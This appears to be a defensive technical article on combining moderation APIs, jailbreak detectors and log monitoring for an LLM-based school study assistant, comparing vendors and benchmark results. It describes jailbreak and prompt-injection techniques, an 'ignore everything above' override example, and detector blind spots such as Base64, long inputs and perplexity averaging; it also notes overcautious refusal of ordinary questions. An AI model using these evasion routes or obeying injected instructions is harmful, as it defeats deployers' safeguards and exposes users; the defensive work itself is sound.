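# Combining jailbreak defences with moderation APIs and continuous monitoring in deployed language models

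## The safeguards around a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Most companies that sell a product based on one did not train the model. Some pay a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, to run the model and return its answers. Others download a model's published weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) and run it on their own machines. In both cases, the company that builds and runs the application is the deployer. Model providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users regularly find ways around the refusals, so many deployers add further checks. They commonly combine a moderation API, a hosted service that scores text or images for categories of harmful content, with a jailbreak layer. This layer consists of one or more separate detectors for attempts to get past the model's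 safeguards. The deployer then monitors its traffic over time for whatever both missed.

### One request, from question to log

The deployer of a hypothetical study assistant for secondary-school pupils uses a hosted model, which the provider runs. The assistant receives one million requests a day. One pupil pastes in a chapter about the First World War and asks for a summary.

The message first reaches the deployer's application code, which adds the standing instructions for the model, the earlier turns of the conversation and an identifier for the pupil. Before calling the model, the code runs an input check. It sends the text to the moderation API and the jailbreak layer, and compares the score from each with limits set by the deployer. If both scores are below the limits, the request goes on to the model. An output check then tests the model's answer in the same way before the pupil sees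 the summary. The code logs the question, the answer, the scores and the decision.

The deployer chooses what happens after a high score. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists common responses, including blocking or changing the answer, ending the session and passing the exchange to a human reviewer. The deployer also has to decide what the code does when a check returns an error or nothing. It can let the request through, which is called failing open, or stop it, which is called failing closed.

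Offline monitoring is the analysis of logged traffic after the answers have gone out. The Frontier Model Forum considers it a cheap way to find patterns that real-time detectors miss. It also requires keeping conversations that users may not want anyone to keep, which is a serious drawback for an application with many underage users.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful content

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic similarly describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Microsoft, as Kumari reports in *Explained*, defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. The damage therefore depends on what those safeguards were meant to stop. Common jailbreaks present the request as role-play, disguise its wording, or approach the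 forbidden subject gradually over several turns.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, a file or an email. The instructions redirect the model against the wishes of the user or the deployer, and the user may have no part in the attack.

Plain harmful content is text that is objectionable in itself, such as a threat or a slur, whether or not it is part of an attack on the model.

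A deployer who has only a moderation API is checking for harmful content, which is related to jailbreaks but not the same. Suppose a pupil gives the study assistant a web page about volcanoes, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling any AI system to end its answers with a pancake recipe. If the assistant obeys, the prompt injection has succeeded, but the page contains nothing harmful for a service that scores text for hate or violence to detect. A pupil who types an insult about a classmate has produced harmful content without trying to get past any safeguard. The two can also overlap, since a jailbreak often carries a harmful request, sometimes in a form that a content classifier does not recognise.

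### Why refusal training is not enough

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a basic limitation of current methods: a model that refuses a direct request may still comply when an attacker rephrases it, splits it into steps or changes the context. Developers can train against each new trick as they find it, but too much of this training makes the model overcautious, and it begins to refuse ordinary medical questions.

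Tests of current systems support this, though most of them measure the model together with the provider's other safeguards, so they provide little evidence about refusal training alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, so the defences are improving. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around 50% when they had ten attempts.

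*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most detailed comparison between providers. The study combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. It then counted universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain. To qualify, a technique needed a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of about $58 and $278 each. Expert guidance raised the counts to 385 and 231. Neither method found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

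That last result needs some care because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. Adaptive attackers use such attacks, changing their approach to suit the particular defence. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A clean score on a fixed set of known techniques is a minimum requirement, which is how FAR.AI presents it.

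Even providers with strong safeguards concentrate them on certain subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker explains that companies have invested in making models robust to a subset of misuse requests, and that models remain much easier to jailbreak on other requests. Providers prioritise weapons and cyberattacks. The company behind the study assistant has its own policy, which no provider trained the model on. That policy covers more everyday concerns, such as bullying, self-harm and sexual content, and perhaps whether the assistant may write pupils' coursework for them.

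The main argument for outside checks is that a separate detector can catch an attack that gets past the model. It can also apply the deployer's own rules, and the deployer can adjust it without waiting for the model to be retrained. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on input and output for the first reason, and compare the resulting system to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine. The comparison holds only to the extent that the model and the filters fail on different attacks.

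Checks outside the model are older than most of the products that now use them. OpenAI launched its Moderation API in 2022. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard model, which is a language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. In September 2024 OpenAI added a moderation model based on GPT-4o that scores images as well as text (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of input and output filters trained on synthetic examples, in early 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, is quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* as saying that the aim was to make a successful jailbreak take enough effort to deter most people. He did not claim that the system was bulletproof. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety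 Report* described defence-in-depth, the combination of safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, as a strategy that developers were adopting. Anthropic now lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5.

### Who controls which safeguard

Four sets of safeguards act on the pupil's request, and the deployer has a different degree of control over each.

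The model provider controls the model's training, any classifiers that run beside it, and how cautious those classifiers are. Anthropic's cyber classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it says the classifiers may change with experience.

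The company that runs the moderation service chooses the categories and trains the model, while the deployer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. When a developer requests scores along with a generated answer, the model still writes the answer, so the scores offer no protection if the application ignores them. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that limits based on its scores may need recalibration.

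The deployer owns the jailbreak layer and the application's logs. It picks the detectors, sets their limits and writes the message that a blocked user sees. The provider may keep its own records, but the deployer cannot search them for attacks.

The provider of a hosted model can interrupt the application with its own safeguards, and the deployer has to plan for these interruptions. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, then release the answer or stop the request before the user sees any of it. For suspected cyber misuse, OpenAI can return an error partway through an answer that the user is already reading. In such cases the application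 receives an error code rather than a score, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust.

Deployers can help limit blocks to the users responsible by attaching a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for the individual user that contains no personal information. If a few pupils keep probing the study assistant for dangerous chemistry, identifiers let OpenAI block only those pupils. Without identifiers, the whole application could lose access. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to undo. Someone whose legitimate biology or security work repeatedly triggers the checks can contact support with the request's details, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains, but rewording the request does not change whether it is allowed.

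The model itself can also become unavailable. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, and according to CybersecAsia the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier, which it claims blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. Deployers that depended on Fable 5 could not shorten the outage, and the model they got back had different safeguards.

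A deployer that runs its own model avoids all of this and can also use activation probes, which hosted services do not normally offer their customers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state instead of its text, so using one requires access to the running model. But the model has no provider's classifiers around it unless the deployer installs them, and its resistance to attack can be weak to begin with. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the share of cases in which a prompt injection attacker succeeded within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Part of that difference may come from the models themselves, but the deployer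 has to make up for it either way.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors return a score, and the deployer treats any score above a set threshold as a flag. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The attack success rate is measured for the whole system, as the share of attempts that get past every safeguard, including the model's own refusals, and obtain the harmful answer.

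Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests to the study assistant with one input detector switched on, and the application blocks everything the detector flags. Suppose also that the model refuses three-quarters of the attacks that reach it. The figures below are invented.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
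| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Missed attacks that the model refuses | 15 | 30 |
| Attacks that obtain the harmful answer | 5 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 10% |

In this test, raising the threshold blocks 15 fewer harmless requests but doubles the number of successful attacks. With a million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, even the setting in the 0.5% column would block close to 5,000 pupils' questions a day by mistake.

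Published attack success rates are difficult to compare because testers count different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that participants in a public contest in November 2026 sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. This is the success rate per attempt, and attackers rarely try only once. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time (1 − 0.972¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a person learns from each refusal and some requests are harder than others, so the true figure could be higher or lower. FAR.AI's 75% threshold applies to a different measure, the share of different harmful requests on which one technique works.

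## What commercial moderation APIs report and what they leave out

OpenAI's moderation service scores content only for harm. Services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the French AI company Mistral can also detect attacks on the model, though their definitions of an attack differ. A deployer needs to know whether a high score indicates harmful content or an attack before deciding how to respond.

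### What OpenAI's service returns

OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes two ways to use the service. An application can send text or an image to a standalone endpoint, an address that accepts requests from other programs, and get back a classification. It can also ask one of OpenAI's models for an answer and request moderation scores in the same call, which is called inline moderation. The standalone endpoint works the same way whichever model wrote the text, so a deployer can use it with any company's model.

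Both routes return an overall flag, which is true if the moderation model classifies the content as potentially harmful. For each of 13 categories, they also return a true or false value and a score between 0 and 1. The standalone result also records whether each score applies to text, images or both.

The 13 categories cover six subjects. Harassment and hate each have a second category for threats. The "illicit" category covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting, and a second category covers such advice when it refers to violence or obtaining a weapon. Self-harm has three categories: content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's stated intention, and instructions. Sexual content has a separate category for material involving anyone under 18, and violence has one for graphic detail.

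The scores measure confidence, not severity. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only violence. The 0.86 means the frame very probably shows violence. When OpenAI released the current model in 2024, it calibrated the scores to reflect more closely the actual probability that the content fits the category.

OpenAI defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and a chapter on the First World War fits that definition. If a study assistant blocked everything that was flagged, it could refuse to summarise the chapter even though the service had classified it correctly.

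Only six categories work on images: the three for self-harm, the two for violence, and general sexual content. Harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors are text-only. According to OpenAI, an image sent without text scores 0 in the text-only categories. This is easy to mistake for a clean result, but it means the service did not check. The war-film example shows small non-zero scores in some of these categories, so the field for input types is a safer guide, as it is empty wherever the service did not assess the image. The service does not classify audio, so the deployer would have to transcribe a pupil's voice message before checking it.

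*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the model's accuracy in each category as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the model flags. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between the two across all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.875 on violence, but only 0.673 on self-harm instructions and 0.637 on threatening harassment. Some of that gap may come from the test set, since AUPRC tends to be lower for rare categories.

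The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024 and notes that they do not cover more recent datasets or models. The language results are equally old. The model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. That is encouraging for a school with many languages, but a language can still be poorly covered after a large improvement if it started from a low level.

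### Scores that arrive with the answer

With inline moderation, a single request returns the generated answer and separate sets of scores for the input and the output. The model generates its answer whatever the scores are, so the application has to hold the answer back until it has checked them.

Streaming makes this harder because many applications show each piece of an answer as the model produces it, but OpenAI sends the moderation scores only once the full output is available. If the study assistant streams a long answer, the pupil may have read nearly all of it before the scores arrive. The deployer can hold the answer until then, but this loses the benefit of streaming. Otherwise, the output check comes too late to protect that pupil, though the deployer can still use the result to send the exchange to a reviewer or count it against an account that keeps submitting flagged content.

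A check can also fail, in which case the field for the input or output contains an error instead of scores. The deployer must decide in advance whether to allow or block the content when this happens. OpenAI advises developers to look at the result type before reading any scores. Code that skips this step might treat a missing score as a low one.

When a model uses tools, which are functions such as a web search or a database query, inline moderation covers the arguments the model writes (search terms, for example) and the output the tool returns, when they appear in the conversation. It does not cover the name, description or schema that the developer gives each tool, where the schema is a formal list of the information the tool accepts. It also does not cover schemas that set the format of an answer.

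Deployers often write the parts that OpenAI's moderation service doesn't check, so the omission may not matter much. The risk is greater with a tool from an outside company, because the model reads the tool's description and someone could hide instructions there. Even if the service checked these descriptions, it would probably miss a harmlessly worded instruction.

### Why none of the categories is "jailbreak"

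Each of OpenAI's categories describes a kind of content, but a user can apply the same jailbreak method to a request for weapons instructions or to a harmless request for a limerick. A content classifier may catch the weapons request if it recognises what the user is asking for, but it does not score the method itself.

This leads to both missed violations and false alarms. Suppose a pupil tells the study assistant to play a character who has no rules, and then asks the character to write her history essay. The deployer forbids this, and the pupil is clearly trying to get around the assistant's instructions. But her message contains no threats, sexual content or advice on illicit acts, so every score can stay low and the request goes through.

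Another pupil asks about ways of hurting himself. The assistant refuses and gives him a helpline number. OpenAI warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and this one has to mention self-harm to be useful. If it is flagged and the application automatically blocks flagged answers, the pupil would see an error message instead of the helpline number. OpenAI suggests using the detailed scores for logging, routing and human review, and this case supports that advice.

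Scoring the answer as well as the question helps against some jailbreaks. If a disguised request gets the model to write readable instructions for a weapon, a content check can find them in the answer without recognising the attack. The check is much less likely to work if the attacker also gets the model to disguise the answer. It also does not help with the history essay, since essays are not in any of the 13 categories.

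*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper that proposes its own jailbreak defence, used OpenAI's moderation service as a baseline. It reported that the service detected between 0 and 64% of attacks, depending on the type, and missed every attack of two types. The service's false positive rate was 2.2%. The proposed defence did much better, but a paper that introduces a defence is not a neutral comparison, and the attacks tailored to particular models targeted old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The variation between attack types is more informative than the ranking, because a deployer who tested the service on only one type could greatly overestimate or underestimate how many jailbreaks it detects.

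### Services that look for attacks

The vendors that offer attack detection use the same terms for different things. Microsoft's Prompt Shields service detects two kinds of attack. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to override the system's rules, for instance through role-play, invented conversation turns or encoded text. A document attack is a prompt injection hidden in outside material.

Amazon Web Services uses "prompt injection" differently. In *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it means a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions, such as getting a banking assistant to give cooking advice. The Guardrails filter also checks for jailbreaks and, in the Standard tier only, for prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions).

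None of AWS's three definitions mentions instructions hidden in a web page, so deployers cannot assume that a filter for "prompt injection" will check for them.

Google's Model Armor puts prompt injection and jailbreak detection in a single filter. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* instead lists jailbreaking as one of 11 categories in a general moderation result, alongside others such as hate, self-harm and requests for medical advice. Mistral added the category with the model it released in March 2026. Applications that still use the previous model, now deprecated, get no jailbreak score.

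Protection also depends on how the application calls the service. On Bedrock, AWS's platform for running models, a developer who has switched on the prompt attack filter must still put tags around the user's text in two of the standard model calls. Otherwise, the filter does not check those calls for prompt attacks. AWS needs the tags to distinguish the user's text from the developer's own instructions ("You are a banking assistant"), which look a lot like an attack.

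Microsoft checks for user attacks when the user's message comes in, and for document attacks both then and when a tool returns output. Its result separates "detected" from "filtered" because the deployer can choose to label an attack without blocking it. Microsoft's Spotlighting feature, in preview, re-encodes outside documents to signal to the model that they are less trustworthy. This makes the documents longer and can push large ones over the input limit. Mistral's built-in guardrails check only the input, so a deployer who wants to score answers has to call the moderation API separately.

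Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists several limits. Model Armor inspects each prompt and answer separately and keeps no conversation history, so it can miss an attack that builds up over several harmless-looking messages. It also does not decode text in Base64 or other encodings. Since July 2025, its attack filter has supported up to 10,000 tokens, which Google estimates is about 40,000 characters. For longer text, the filter returns either a match or a result marked as skipped, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The application should not treat a skipped check as a pass, and the same applies to OpenAI's zeros for images.

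Mistral's service can classify a whole conversation, which might suit the study assistant better than checking one message at a time. Mistral (2026) gives the limit as 128,000 tokens and claims strong performance on long exchanges, though this is the vendor's assessment of its own product.

Language coverage affects security because translating a request into a less common language is a known way around safeguards. Google has tested its filters in nine languages and says that quality may vary in others. AWS's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, while the Standard tier supports many more. AWS says in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages.

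Deployers can use most of these services with models from other companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a separate call, ApplyGuardrail, that works with self-hosted and third-party models. Google supports applications on other clouds, and Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes an API that analyses model inputs. A dash in the table marks a detail to confirm with the vendor.

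| Service | Content scored | Attack detection | Other companies' models | Streaming | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 categories, six of which cover images | No | Yes, through the standalone endpoint | Inline scores arrive after the full answer | Tested in 40 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | None; attacks only | User prompts and documents | Available as a separate API | — | — |
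| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Jailbreaks and overrides; leakage in the Standard tier | Yes, through ApplyGuardrail | Works with streamed model calls | Three in Classic, many in Standard |
| Google Model Armor | Hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, child sexual abuse material | Jailbreaks and prompt injection in one filter | Yes, including on other clouds | Text only, in preview since May 2026 | Tested in nine |
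| Mistral moderation | Ten categories besides jailbreaking | Jailbreaking category | Yes, through the moderation API | Built-in guardrails run before the answer starts | Multilingual, according to Mistral |

### What independent tests have found

Early comparisons focused more on attacks than on commercial services. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods with 160 forbidden questions and found that none of eight external defences stopped every attack. Even lightweight defences stopped the attacks that a program had generated by varying a few human-written prompts, because those attacks resembled one another. A high detection rate on such attacks is therefore not very impressive.

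*RealHarm* (2025) tested commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Google (Perspective API) and Microsoft (Azure AI Content Safety) on real failures by deployed applications. The services had low false positive rates but detected only 10–50% of the unsafe conversations. Many of these conversations were not jailbreaks, and some involved misinformation, which a service cannot reliably identify without a source of facts to check against. The detection rates are therefore better evidence of how many failures fall outside the services' content categories than of how well the services handle attackers.

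The most useful recent comparison is *BELLS-O* (2026), in which Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three works for a company that sells such systems. They tested content moderation on requests five times, using 1,100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's service detected 74.1% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. The best system, a downloadable guard model called Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, detected 94.9% and flagged none of the harmless prompts.

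OpenAI's average combines very different results across categories. The service caught 95% of requests about physical harm and 90% of those about cyberattacks, but only 38% in the category for scams and manipulation, 46% for privacy and 47% for academic dishonesty, spam and similar problems. OpenAI's list has no dedicated category for any of those last three. Averaging the other eight gives about 85%, which is a fairer estimate of how well the service does what OpenAI designed it to do. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a school that cares about cheating.

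Microsoft's general text analysis service, which is separate from Prompt Shields, detected 52.9% of the requests in a single run, including 93% of the sexual requests and 7% of the cyber requests. Two services that both advertise content moderation could give a deployer quite different protection.

Waibl and colleagues also tested detection of harmful answers, which matters most once a jailbreak has worked. OpenAI's service detected 69.9% of the answers overall, 84% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 75% of those about cyberattacks. No one had tried to disguise the answers. One uncensored model wrote them all, so the rates could differ for text from other models.

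The jailbreak test used about 17,000 attacks and 1,945 harmless requests from several datasets. It left out OpenAI's moderation service because most specialised systems were run only on their main task. Lakera Guard, a commercial service that screens for both harmful content and attacks, had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

The 81.9% figure is not a forecast of false alarms on everyday traffic, because many of the harmless requests were written as jailbreaks, for example an innocent question inside a role-play scenario. Waibl and colleagues counted a flag on these as a mistake because they were measuring harmful intent, but a deployer who wants to know when users are probing the safeguards might count it as a success. In the content test, which used ordinary harmless prompts, Lakera Guard in its default setting flagged 20.3% of them.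 At that rate the study assistant would get about 200,000 false flags a day, still far too many to block automatically.

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, did better on this trade-off. Asked only whether each prompt was harmful, it detected 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. It took 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 for Lakera Guard, and cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, or roughly $1,050 a day for a million daily requests of similar length.

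*BELLS-O* did not include Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor, so a deployer cannot use its results to choose between them. All three can log detections without blocking anything, so the deployer can compare them on its own traffic before any pupil has an answer blocked.

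## How separate jailbreak detectors work

Jailbreak detectors differ most in the inputs they need. Many need only the text of a request or an answer, so they work with any main model. Others need the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), or the internal numbers the main model computes as it runs.

### Small prompt classifiers

A small prompt classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one example. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and labels each prompt benign or malicious, without giving a category of harm.

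Prompt Guard 2 can take only 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. To test it on longer inputs, ServiceNow's researchers cut them into overlapping pieces, scored each piece and kept the highest score. This works, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a pupil pasted in a harmless chapter that was cut into 20 pieces, and each piece had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the request could have up to a 10% chance of being blocked.

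Small classifiers can do very well on attacks that look familiar and very badly on others. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard and nine other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model. Prompt Guard let through none of the handwritten jailbreaks and only 8% of the attacks from GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. But it let through 42% of the attacks from AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts, and 94% from DrAttack, which breaks a request into innocent-looking parts. It also let through every prompt in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. A detector that looks for tricks might reasonably ignore plain harmful requests like these, but a deployer who relied on it alone would have no protection against them.

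*GuardrailAgent* found a similar pattern. Prompt Guard caught every attack built on two well-known role-play templates and none of the attacks encoded in Base64. Llama Guard 4, a much larger model, caught every Base64 attack but only 49% of the attacks built on one template and 65% of those built on the other.

The defence in *GuardrailAgent* also works on text alone, but it compares each prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in a store of known attacks. If none is close enough, a language model checks the prompt against summaries of known attack strategies. The output check uses a separate store of compromised answers. The deployer can add a new attack to the store of attacks without retraining anything, though each lookup that reaches the language model requires an extra model call.

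### Guard models with fixed categories

Guard models typically have billions of parameters. The deployer's code puts the request, or the request and the answer, into a template with instructions, and the guard model outputs its verdict as text. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The refusal label would help a deployer avoid blocking messages like the study assistant's helpline reply.

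ServiceNow's AprielGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model, checks for harmful content and attacks separately. An instruction to ignore everything above and reply with "Hello" counts as an attack with safe content, while a direct request for bomb-making instructions counts as unsafe content without an attack. The pupil's role-play request for a history essay is also an attack with safe content, but AprielGuard may not label it that way, because only about 21,000 of its 328,000 training examples were of this kind.

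AprielGuard also treats conversations differently from single messages. In a conversation, it checks the assistant's replies for harmful content and the user's messages for attacks. If a pupil types a threat and the assistant replies politely, AprielGuard can therefore label the conversation safe. A deployer has to submit the pupil's message on its own to detect the threat.

All of these models generate text, which is not always a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that two guard models sometimes began to answer the harmful request instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young identified these cases automatically and confirmed only a sample by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study also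 capped each response at 128 tokens, or about 100 words, which limited how complete the harmful answers could be. Still, application code should accept only the verdicts it expects, treat anything else as a failed check, and never show a guard model's raw output to a user.

### Policies supplied at run time

A guard model with fixed categories can't enforce a rule that its developers left out. gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes a written policy along with the text to classify. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The study assistant's deployer could write a rule against completing graded coursework, with examples of acceptable help, and change the rule the same day if teachers complained.

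The flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard has drawbacks. The models are larger than most guard models, and writing out their reasoning before the verdict takes time. They also have no default policy, so the result depends on how well the deployer writes one. ServiceNow's researchers had to supply their own policy before they could compare gpt-oss-safeguard with AprielGuard.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, provide some evidence on whether instructions can replace training. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, on a classification task with instructions only, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. Smaller models that they had trained for the task stopped more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than Claude did with any of these methods. The result doesn't transfer directly to gpt-oss-safeguard, because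 its developers trained it to follow policies. But it suggests that a deployer with a stable policy and enough traffic may do better to train a classifier.

### How guard models do on unseen prompts

A detector's score on a public benchmark can be misleading if its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. Young tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 145 written for the study. The table shows the share of prompts that each of five models classified correctly.

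| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard did best on content moderation in *BELLS-O*. A deployer who chose it from that result alone would not expect it to miss most of a new set.

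Part of the gap comes from how Young built the two sets. About 500 of the published prompts are harmless conversations, while a model should refuse 135 of the 145 new ones. This makes the published set easier for a permissive model. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97% of the harmless prompts in the study and caught only 22% of the harmful ones, old and new together. It did no worse on the new attacks than on attacks in general, so its 26-point drop is very weak evidence of an effect from familiarity. Qwen3Guard's drop is stronger evidence, because it caught 82% of all the harmful prompts.

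Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the benchmarks, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts also differ from the published ones, most of which are openly harmful or follow known jailbreak templates. The new ones often present a request as business or research. The best model caught only 25% of the 28 business prompts, though it's debatable whether some of these are harmful. One of Young's examples asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), and many deployers would want their model to answer that.

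With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The prompt counts are also inconsistent, adding up to 1,545 by source. I would not choose between two guard models based on these figures, but Qwen3Guard's fall is far too large to be sampling error.

Young also tried different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven of them, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A deployer who changes a guard model's standard instructions therefore needs to test it again. The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones.

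### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model, without considering what it means. For each token in the prompt, the model gives the probability p of that token following the ones before it. The filter combines these probabilities over all n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter flags a prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Computing perplexity requires token probabilities, but the deployer can get these from a small downloadable model that runs beside the application, so the method also works when the main model is hosted.

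The perplexity filter is suited to catching attacks like GCG, which often add strings of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity even when their content is harmful, so a role-play jailbreak in good English passes easily. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the filter missed 62% of the GCG attacks and all of the attacks of the other five types.

Even a nonsense string can pass a perplexity filter, partly because the filter averages over the whole prompt. If a prompt has 500 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, its overall perplexity is only about 25. Scoring short stretches separately would catch the string, but it would also flag unusual but harmless text, such as a pupil's list of chemical formulas.

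### Perturbing the prompt and voting

SmoothLLM is a defence that relies on the fact that machine-made attack strings tend to stop working when some of their characters change. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and sends every copy to the main model. A simple check then classifies each answer as a refusal or a successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers in the majority. It only needs to send prompts and read answers, so it works with a hosted model.

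Voting makes fragile attacks much less likely to succeed but can make robust ones more likely to. With five copies and independent results, an attack that has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each copy passes the vote about 6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance passes about 99% of the time. A fluent jailbreak is probably closer to the robust case, because the main model can still interpret a role-play scenario that contains a few typos.

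The extra computation is also hard to justify for a busy application, since running five copies of each request turns the study assistant's million daily requests into five million model calls. The changed characters may also lower the quality of answers to harmless questions, because a mistyped date or chemical formula could change what is being asked.

### Grading requests with token scores

SelfGrader, the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, has a language model grade each request from 0 to 100. It reads the model's scores for all 101 possible numbers, converts them to probabilities and uses these to calculate an average grade. If the model gives 20 and 80 a probability of 50% each, the request gets a grade of 50, whereas a written answer would show only one of those numbers.

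The detector does this twice, once for how malicious the request is (M) and once for how benign it is (B), and combines the results:

score = ½M + ½(100 − B)

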